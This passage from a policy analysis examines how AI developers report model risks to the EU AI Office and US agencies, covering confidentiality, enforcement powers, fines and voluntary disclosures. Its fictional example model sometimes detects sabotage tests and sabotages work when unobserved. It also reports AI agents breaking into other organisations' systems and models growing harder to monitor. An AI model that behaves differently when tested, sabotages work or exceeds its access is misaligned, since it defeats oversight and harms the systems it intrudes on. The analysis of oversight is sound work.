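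For other updates, the company has five business days from when it has "confirmed" the update, meaning that the right people inside the company have approved it. Slow approval therefore postpones the deadline, although an unreasonable delay would break the commitment. A separate commitment sets firmer limits for serious incidents, with initial reports due within two to 15 days depending on the harm.

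### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

The Code imposes lighter requirements on a model that is no more dangerous than one the company has already assessed. The older model, called the "safe reference model", must have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the Code appeared on July 10, 2025 can also serve as the reference model, without a report. In either case, the company must know the reference model well and have no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

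The newer model qualifies for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from small gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The company must still send a Model Report and justify the comparison. But it does not need external evaluators for that risk, and if the comparison holds for every identified risk, it can skip the six-monthly updates. It also does not have to publish a summary. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

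This should mainly help a company that releases a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. Using models from before July 2025 is harder to defend, because the AI Office may never have received the evidence that the older model was safe.

### What the AI Office and the public may see

The AI Office's copy must have no redactions "unless they are required by national security laws" that apply to the signatory. Signatories may not remove trade secrets, because EU confidentiality rules protect the document once the Office receives it. Illinois, by contrast, allows trade secrets to be removed from audit reports.

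The exception could still matter for American companies. If a developer tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons using classified material, US law might forbid it to send the results to Brussels. The AI Office would then have the least information about one of the four risks that every signatory must examine.

The public version is much less detailed. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may remove material that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. A published Model Report summary must at least describe the results and the defences at a high level. The company makes the first judgement about whether publication is necessary, so a missing summary does not prove that it failed to send the full report.

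### Who has signed, and what others send

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains the commitment on Model Reports. Many of the smaller signatories will probably never submit a Model Report, because they do not make models with systemic risk.

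The list does not include Meta or the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. According to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, Meta objected that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI".

Providers that do not sign the Code must still meet the duties in Article 55. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they must report the measures they have taken and show how these satisfy the Act, for instance through a "gap analysis" that compares them with the Code. They can also expect more requests for information and for access to their models. Their reports have no fixed list of contents or six-monthly timetable, so a non-signatory could begin with a much less detailed document than a Model Report, and the AI Office would have to ask for the rest. A signatory that found the Code too demanding could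 withdraw at any time.

Outsiders know little about the reports themselves. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* page directs companies to send Model Reports, and non-signatories' compliance reports, through a secure platform called EU SEND. The page does not list the senders or give the number of reports received. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI outlined how its practices match the Code in July 2026, but this outline does not replace a Model Report. Early reports may have been incomplete, because the AI Office promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith if they needed time to carry out every measure.

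The AI Office discusses the Code with companies in a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes the July 17, 2026 meeting, where the AI Office explained how data on people's use of a released model can supplement pre-release tests. Such data can show that a justification in a Model Report no longer holds.

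The participants also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' frameworks, which allow a company to consider going ahead with a more capable model because a competitor has already released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office wants companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards. If a company relied on one, the argument would belong in its reasons for proceeding, where an official could question whether the competitor's model was as dangerous as the company claimed.

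### The dispute over paperwork

While the Code was still in draft, companies complained that it would make them write too much. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticized a proposal for reports every six months on whether a company was following its safety framework and whether the framework was adequate. The paper argued that a fixed schedule ignored the level of risk and would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce "redundant documentation". It proposed that companies update their Model Reports only after major shifts in a model's risk.

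The final Code gave the companies part of what they wanted. They assess their frameworks at least once a year instead of twice, and do not have to send those assessments to the AI Office automatically. They still update Model Reports every six months, but only for their most capable released models. No update is due if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, or if the company will release a more capable model in less than a month.

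In their statement on the finished chapter, the drafters mention "difficult trade-offs" but do not answer the complaint directly. Their answer is mostly in the Code itself, which makes the level of detail proportionate to the risk and lets companies reuse assessments that are still valid. A company can refer to documents it has already sent, or cover several models in one report if their assessments depend on each other. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail. The drafters' case is also stronger because only 5 to 15 providers are expected, so these demands would fall mainly on companies that can afford them.

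The objection that updates are redundant is fairly weak against the final version, since a model that has not changed needs no scheduled update. The updates could still take considerable work. Each six-monthly update requires a full risk assessment, apart from the parts that remain valid, and the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most model evaluations. If Larkfield gave L7 a new tool in August 2027, it might have to send the AI Office an updated report by mid-October, even if its engineers thought the tool harmless. They would have to show that it was harmless, which the companies' preferred rule would not have required.

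## European Union: who may read a Model Report and what the AI Office can do

The confidentiality of an unredacted Model Report depends mainly on Article 78 of the EU AI Act, which covers more people than California's need-to-know rule and lets officials share what they hold in several situations. The AI Office can also do far more with a report than Cal OES can with a summary. It can demand further documents, test the model, ask for the model to be withdrawn and fine the company.

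### What Article 78 protects

Article 78 binds the Commission, the national authorities that supervise products on the market, the bodies that certify products, and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application" of the Act. The last group would include an outside expert whom the Commission hires to test a model. All of them must keep what they learn in their work confidential, so as to protect in particular:

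- intellectual property, business information and trade secrets, including source code;
- the effective implementation of the Act, for example through inspections and audits;
- public and national security;
- criminal and administrative proceedings;
- classified information.

Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive lists exceptions to trade secret protection, including journalism and exposing wrongdoing to protect the public interest.

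Authorities may request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing risk and using their powers. They must have "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures and delete the data as soon as they no longer need it. Deleting data limits what a thief could take, but if the AI Office applied the rule strictly, it might lose old reports that show how a company's models had changed over several years.

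Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised Article 78 for favouring secrecy, arguing that authorities could disclose information only where "strictly necessary", while companies could block disclosure merely by claiming a trade secret. The first point misreads the article, which uses "strictly necessary" to limit what authorities may ask for, not what they may disclose. The second point is stronger, because Article 78 does not require a company to prove that its information is secret. The Commission's procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), partly fix this for cases that could lead to a fine. The Commission can make a company justify each claim of secrecy, document by document, and can treat the information as not confidential if the company fails to do so.

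### The possible readers

Article 78 does not limit a report to particular officials within the AI Office, so the Commission decides which of its staff can read it. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. Under the implementing regulation, it must check an expert's information security before the appointment, and the expert must promise to keep sensitive material confidential. The Commission must also consider whether the expert had a contract with any AI provider during at least the previous 12 months. This could complicate appointments, since many of the people best able to test frontier models have recently worked with the companies that make them.

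A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office. Its members do not receive Model Reports automatically, but the panel can ask the Commission to request information it needs for its work. The Commission can also appoint panel members as evaluators without an open call.

National authorities have narrower access. Under Article 75 of the Act as adopted in 2024, an authority investigating a high-risk AI system, such as software that screens job applicants, can ask the AI Office for information about the model it is built on. The AI Office has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. That could be a few pages of a Model Report rather than all of it, and the national authority must also keep those pages confidential under Article 78.

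Article 78 also does not prevent authorities from exchanging information and issuing warnings, including across borders, and it does not override duties to provide information under a member state's criminal law. The Commission may share confidential information with a regulator outside the EU only under an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. If New York's sharing power extends to foreign authorities, DIGIT could send the AI Office a summary without such an arrangement, but the AI Office would need one before sending confidential information back.

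A competitor's lawyers might also read a developer's Model Report, for example if the Commission wants to fine the competitor and uses the report as evidence of what careful companies do. Once the Commission has issued its preliminary findings, a limited number of the competitor's outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. They may not show the report to their client, and may use it only for the case and related proceedings. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm its owner more than it would help the defence. If the case reached the EU courts, the judges could also examine the evidence.

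### Requests from the public

Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's access-to-documents law, lets any EU citizen or resident request documents the Commission holds, including those written by others, such as a Model Report. California's legislature excluded internal-use summaries from its public-records law, but Article 78 contains no such exclusion, so the Commission would have to justify a refusal under the regulation's general exceptions.

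Three of these exceptions fit a Model Report well. The Commission must refuse access if disclosure would undermine public security, which should cover the wording of a successful jailbreak or the steps of a virology test. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only some passages qualify for an exception, the Commission must release the rest. The exceptions generally last at most 30 years, although the one for commercial interests can last longer.

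The Commission must consult the company before deciding whether to release a report, unless the answer is already clear. The Commission has 15 working days to reply to the requester, which it can extend by another 15 in exceptional cases. If it refuses, the requester can ask it to reconsider, and then go to the General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman.

Much would depend on whether the Commission had to examine the report passage by passage. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice accepted a general presumption that disclosing documents from a cartel investigation would harm the companies and the investigation, so the Commission could refuse access without assessing each document. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), by contrast, the Court upheld the European Medicines Agency's decision to release a redacted clinical study report because the drug company had not shown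 specifically how disclosing the remaining passages would harm it.

A Model Report on an ordinary release resembles the clinical report, because in both cases a company uses its own test results to justify putting a product on the market. If the Commission had opened an investigation into the developer, the cartel case would be the closer comparison. A journalist would therefore probably have a better chance of obtaining the report before an investigation than during one. Even before an investigation, the released version might add little to what the company had already published, except the company's overall reasoning and any results that were embarrassing but not useful to an attacker or competitor.

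### The powers, from questions to recall

The AI Office exercises these powers on the Commission's behalf. They become more intrusive from Article 91 to Article 93, and Article 101 allows fines for breaches at any stage.

| Article | What the Commission can do | When it can do it |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information | When it needs them to assess compliance |
| 92 | Evaluate the model itself | When the information it has gathered is not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk |
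| 93 | Request steps to comply or reduce risk, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | When necessary; an order to reduce systemic risk requires serious concerns from an evaluation |
| 101 | Impose a fine | When a company breaks the rules, or fails to cooperate, intentionally or through negligence |

Larkfield's fictional model L7 sometimes recognised its sabotage tests as tests. In a case like this, the AI Office could first use Article 91 to request all the test transcripts and the company's analysis of them. If these were insufficient, it could run its own tests under Article 92.

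The implementing regulation gives the Commission unusually strong powers at that second step. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also require the company to stop logging the Commission's tests, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. Without those logs, Larkfield couldn't study the AI Office's staged situations and train L7 to behave well in them.

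If the AI Office found that L7 often sabotaged work when it did not suspect a test, it could ask Larkfield under Article 93 to extend its monitoring or take L7 off the EU market. Withdrawal stops a company from supplying a model, while a recall also aims to end the use of copies already supplied. A recall would work fairly well for a model that customers use through the company's servers, but it could not retrieve the copies of a model whose weights anyone can download.

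A company that ignores a request under Article 93 risks a fine. The Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. The case must be urgent, with a risk of serious damage, and the company must appear to have broken the Act. A Model Report may arrive only on the day of release, so the AI Office would need some other warning to use this power before customers had access.

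None of the market measures would directly stop Larkfield's own staff from using L7. The AI Office could ask for other measures to reduce the risk, but a company might argue that the Act exempts research and testing before a model's release.

### How large a fine could be

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as the higher of €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover:

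maximum fine = the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × annual turnover

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million, because 3 percent of that is €15 million. Below that turnover the fixed amount applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could face a fine worth 30 percent of it. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million.

Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $403 billion in 2025. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, the maximum fine would be about $12.1 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so a court there would have to find about 12,000 violations to reach the same amount.

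These are maximum fines, and the Commission must set a proportionate amount that takes account of the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The maximum depends on turnover in the previous financial year, so it rises for a fast-growing company while an investigation continues.

The procedure could take a long time. After the Commission issues its preliminary findings, the company has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission can impose a fine within five years of the breach. Each investigative step, including a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years. Time spent in the EU courts does not count towards that limit.

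A company can be fined for refusing access to a model, ignoring a formal request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if it has not released a dangerous model. The AI Office can therefore challenge a vague Model Report in a way that Cal OES cannot. If Larkfield sent four sentences of reassurance, the AI Office could ask for the figures behind them and penalise a misleading answer.

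### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted that July and known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 or later. It left the start dates for confidentiality and fines in Article 113 of the EU AI Act unchanged. Article 78, the confidentiality provision, has applied since August 2, 2025, so it also protected reports that arrived during the year before enforcement.

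Providers have longer, until August 2, 2027, to bring models released before August 2, 2025 into line with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The AI Office first used its powers on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent providers a "Simple request for information", with extra questions on Article 55 for those whose models pose systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models. It also asked how much access companies gave outside evaluators, what they did with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they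 monitored models after release.

A Model Report should already answer much of this, so the AI Office seems to have asked because it wanted more information than it had. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but she said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to reply.

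The Commission sharpened its public warnings after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during the summer. On September 11, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said "in extreme cases" the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

In October the AI Office sent both companies requests about the incidents. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The Commission asked for more detail in November. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists questions about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier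 models are becoming harder to monitor, a development that companies should describe in their Model Reports under the Code.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December 4 Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, so the AI Office had not gone beyond Article 91 in either case.

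Legal experts doubt that the Act covers the incidents, which happened during tests, because it exempts research. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That argument should be stronger for a model already on the EU market, since its provider has a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk.

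Timing is also a problem, because OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, before the power to fine took effect on August 2. The Commission might avoid this problem by pursuing weaknesses in risk management that continued after that date. It could more easily punish a misleading answer to one of its requests, because neither the research exemption nor the start date would help the company much.

Large fines could also provoke political backlash. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law. Researchers and civil-society groups wrote a letter urging the Commission to use its new powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that the first three to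 six months would probably "set the tone for years".

### Can the AI Office check what it receives?

A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, including 34 people in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. Other counts of the specialists are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36, and the New York Times later counted about 40 people in the safety unit.

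If only 5 to 15 companies make models with systemic risk, as the Code's drafters expected, 38 safety staff would be two to eight people per company. The full team is much larger than the two positions California proposed for Cal OES, but it is still small for the work, which includes reading long reports and their six-monthly updates, following up incidents, and running tests that the companies assign to large research teams. Touzet wants the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models.

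The Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support the AI Office in work that includes testing models. It has also opened confidential channels for complaints and whistleblower reports. An employee who knew that their company had left a failed test out of its Model Report could tell the AI Office, which could then ask the company for that specific test.

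Critics doubt that this is enough. In an open letter to EU leaders, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, argued that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), they want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where needed, stronger measures. The newsletter also quotes Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, as saying that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

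The Commission's main answer on capacity is a proposal for 38 additional posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget, so that the AI Office can "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks". The official who spoke to Soares also said that the AI Office planned a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Neither plan deals directly with verification, since new staff would help only if enough of them could test models, and a dialogue still relies on what companies choose to explain.

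The critics' case is stronger on the AI Office's capacity than on its legal authority. The Office doesn't have to accept a company's declaration, since under Article 92 it can repeat the company's tests or design its own. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed going further by putting EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The existing rules allow an evaluator the same access as an employee, but only for a particular evaluation, after the Commission has decided that one is needed. A permanent team might notice a problem that the company had left out of its Model Report and that the AI Office hadn't thought to ask about.

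## The US federal government: from a reporting order to voluntary disclosure

The US federal government does not require AI developers to send it their risk assessments. For about a year under President Joe Biden, it required some developers to report safety-test results. Donald Trump ended that requirement in January 2025, and officials have since relied on what companies agree to share, including access to unreleased models.

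### The 2023 reporting order

The reporting duty came from *Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. Biden therefore did not need a new statute to create the duty, but a later president could also cancel it without one.

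The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to. This meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, public health or the economy. Companies had to report on:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
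- who owned and held the models' weights, and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws, and what the company had done in response.

Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, the reported results had to include those from any tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. A company that had run no such tests had no such results to report, and the state laws later left the same gap. The order required the results themselves, whereas the state laws require a summary. The order also covered planned training, so officials could learn about a model before it existed.

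The order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 computing operations, the figure the states later adopted, but it set no minimum revenue. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was only 10^23 operations. A specialised biology model can be dangerous at a much smaller size than a chatbot, and the state laws would not cover most such models.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations would take a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs are slower, but anyone with such a cluster could have produced a reportable model within a few months.

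### The quarterly rule that never took effect

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regular reporting schedule in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would have notified the bureau every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent them questions, and the law firm Steptoe notes that they would have had to answer.

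The power to ask those questions would have made the proposal much stronger than California's law, which gives Cal OES no such power. The proposal would also have given earlier warning. Larkfield, the fictional developer of L7, tells California about its model 80 days after staff start using it, but under the proposal it would have reported the training run to the federal government up to six months before the run began.

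Locke Lord (2024), another law firm, says the bureau would have treated everything companies submitted as confidential under the Defense Production Act. Section 705 of that act forbids officials to disclose confidential information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm national defence. An official who deliberately breaks this rule can go to prison for up to a year.

Little is publicly known about what companies sent while the order was in force. The department surveyed developers in early 2024 as a pilot for the rule but did not publish their answers. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department issued a final rule. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now lists the order as defunct.

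### Testing agreements

The main federal channel is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit in the Commerce Department that began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to the news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

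Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce.

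Officials can learn more about a model's abilities by testing it directly than from any summary. If Larkfield reported that L7 broke into 9 of 20 simulated networks, Cal OES would have to accept the figure, while CAISI could run its own simulation. With classified material, CAISI could also test the model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, which a company may not have the clearance to do thoroughly.

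Government testing is a weaker way to learn about the company. A government tester with access to L7 might not learn how many employees can use the unfiltered version or how much of the model's activity Larkfield monitors. An internal-use summary could include both. A company can also decline to offer a particular model for testing, since the agreements are voluntary.

NIST's announcement does not describe the confidentiality terms, but federal law gives companies some protection. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) the Supreme Court held that the exemption covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Classified test results have a separate exemption.

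In June 2026, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story described in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was still expected to test models and share the results within the government. Some officials complained that the new order gave another group work that CAISI was already doing.

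### The June 2026 order and the September accord

Trump signed that order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

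The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could take part by offering a single day. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A full 30 days would have covered most of Anthropic's internal use of Mythos Preview.

The order is also narrow, because it covers models only on the basis of their cyber capabilities. It would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but excellent at helping with pathogens, though CAISI could still test that model under its own agreements.

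Section 3 states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models. It does not rule out a future reporting duty. The law firm Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that the voluntary framework could become a basis for more federal oversight.

Outsiders cannot judge the framework. The White House finished it in August but planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on September 10. The framework presumably contains the rules the order calls for on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. Secrecy makes sense for the tests, since a developer could train a model to do well on them or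 an attacker could learn what the government fears. It is harder to justify for the rules on who may read the results. California, for example, publishes its access rule and keeps only the summaries private.

On September 29, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The last three could uncover problems that a risk assessment should report. But the reports go no further than the committee, and none of the four layers includes telling the government.

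The accord creates no new legal requirements, although it acknowledges that lawmakers may eventually make its measures law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

### What companies promise to tell governments

Companies have also made voluntary promises, but most leave them a lot of discretion. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, agreed to be open about how they manage severe risks. They also agreed to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Because the commitment does not specify who decides what is appropriate, each company decides for itself in practice.

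The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is more specific. If a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", the company "aims" to share information with the authorities where this would help the development of safe AI. The information may include test results and plans for reducing the risk. The promise applies only once the company has concluded that its safeguards do not control the danger, and a company that concludes this would probably not release the model anyway. Officials would benefit more from hearing about a dangerous capability that the company believes it has under control, because they could check whether the company is right.

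Anthropic made a firmer promise in the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, saying it would notify a US government entity if a model needed stronger protection than the company's baseline standard. An outsider could check this fairly easily, since Anthropic also announced when it adopted the stronger standard. But a one-line notice without any test results would have met the commitment.

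A voluntary promise can still have legal force. California fines large developers that break their own published frameworks, so a developer could be fined for failing to notify the federal government if its framework clearly promised to do so. A promise to share information "as appropriate" would be very hard to enforce.

### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their researchers had been testing the cryptographic abilities of unreleased models. In the joint statement published by Anthropic (2026), the companies said they had "promptly reported" the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not name any algorithm or disclose their methods.

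| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| "Recent months" | The two companies find the weaknesses and report them to the government |
| November 30 | Anthropic announces a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers; independent cryptographers call it impractical |
| December 2 | The NSA urges a faster move to the newer encryption, citing private disclosures from AI companies; Anthropic, OpenAI and six other technology companies back the call |
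| December 2 | The NSA and two other federal bodies say that there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| December 5 | The companies confirm that the warning referred to their findings |

The confidential disclosure seems to have worked well. The government received the findings before the public did, and it could tell people what to do without explaining how to carry out an attack. The companies said the newer standards use different mathematics and don't have the same weaknesses. They plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than previously planned.

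The public announcements went less smoothly. The NSA's notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", while the joint federal statement the same day was much calmer. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the severity and that cryptocurrencies plunged. The December 5 statements were partly an attempt to address these problems.

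No law clearly required the companies to report what they had found. The three states ask for summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and a weakness in someone else's mathematics is not such an assessment. A company might have to summarize a related assessment, such as one of whether an unsupervised model could use its code-breaking skill to carry out a major cyberattack, but the summary would not have to mention the weakness itself. The 2023 order came closer because it required results from tests of whether models could find software flaws, but a company could have argued that a flaw in an algorithm's mathematics is not a flaw in software.

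The companies' own promises might not have applied either. The two companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. If Google had found the same weaknesses and judged them the same way, the discovery might not have met the condition in its 2025 framework. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, cited the White House Accord when he called on companies to act responsibly, but the two companies did more than the accord's four layers require.

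The episode is good evidence that leading companies will sometimes share very sensitive findings without a legal duty, but weaker evidence that they would do so when the news was bad for them. The weaknesses had "always existed", so neither company was at fault, and both rely on the same encryption as everyone else. The announcement also advertised how capable their unreleased models were. A company that discovered its model had been sabotaging safety research would have more reason to stay silent, because reporting it could bring lawsuits, delay a release or help a competitor.

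Outsiders also cannot check whether the companies acted "promptly", because the companies withheld the exact timeline of their discoveries. They may have had a good reason, since the dates could help a rival estimate how hard the work was. But the delay could have been two days or two months. A legal deadline would at least give an official a standard to check the dates against in private.

The public record also cannot show how often companies keep such findings to themselves. The December case involved two disclosures, but the record would look the same if a third laboratory had discovered the same weaknesses in September and told nobody.

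The federal government was probably a better recipient for this information than a state emergency office, since the NSA employs specialists who could assess the mathematics and has secure facilities for storing it. But the agency has a conflict of interest because it both gathers foreign intelligence and protects American systems, so it may want to exploit a weakness before others repair it. In this case it urged people to replace the vulnerable encryption, but only the companies and the government know what else they agreed to keep secret.

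### Attempts to override the state laws

The Trump administration relies on voluntary disclosure, but it has also tried to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order called Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state rules. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling.

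The Justice Department has since joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A victory there would not end the private summaries, because the Colorado law regulates something different. The December order also asked officials to identify state laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the First Amendment. Developers could challenge the summaries on those grounds, but the argument would probably be stronger against the public reports, because they require a company to speak to everyone.

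Congress could do much more. Pillsbury reports that in June 2026 members of both parties released a discussion draft that would create a federal AI framework and temporarily override certain state laws. According to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026*, the White House's own proposal would override state laws and create no new regulatory bodies. AGORA listed it as not enacted in July. By early December Congress had still not overridden the state laws, and developers were preparing for the New York and Illinois laws to take effect in January.

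The effect on the summaries would depend on which laws Congress overrode and what it put in their place. Suppose a two-year pause on state regulation of frontier models took effect on March 1, 2027, with no federal reporting duty. Larkfield would not have to send its March 31 summary to any of the three states. It could let CAISI test L7, but officials might not learn that monitoring software had missed 15 percent of the model's activity. By the time the pause ended in 2029, Larkfield might have replaced L7 several times, and the states would have a two-year gap in their records.

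A federal law that stopped states from regulating developers would probably leave in place the public-records exemptions for summaries the states already held, since those exemptions govern the states' own documents. A carefully written law would explicitly preserve them, because otherwise a journalist could argue that the exemptions had ended along with the duty to report.

A federal replacement could also improve on the state system. One agency with classified facilities and technical staff would be easier to secure than three state offices, and it could compare a company's report with its own tests of the model. Congress could give that agency the power to ask follow-up questions, as the Commerce Department proposed in 2024. But according to AGORA's summary, the White House proposal includes no new body to receive such reports, and the June order relies on companies to volunteer. If Congress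 overrode the state laws on those terms, the United States would lose its main legal duty to report the risks of internal use.

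## The July 2026 agent incidents and California's proposed changes

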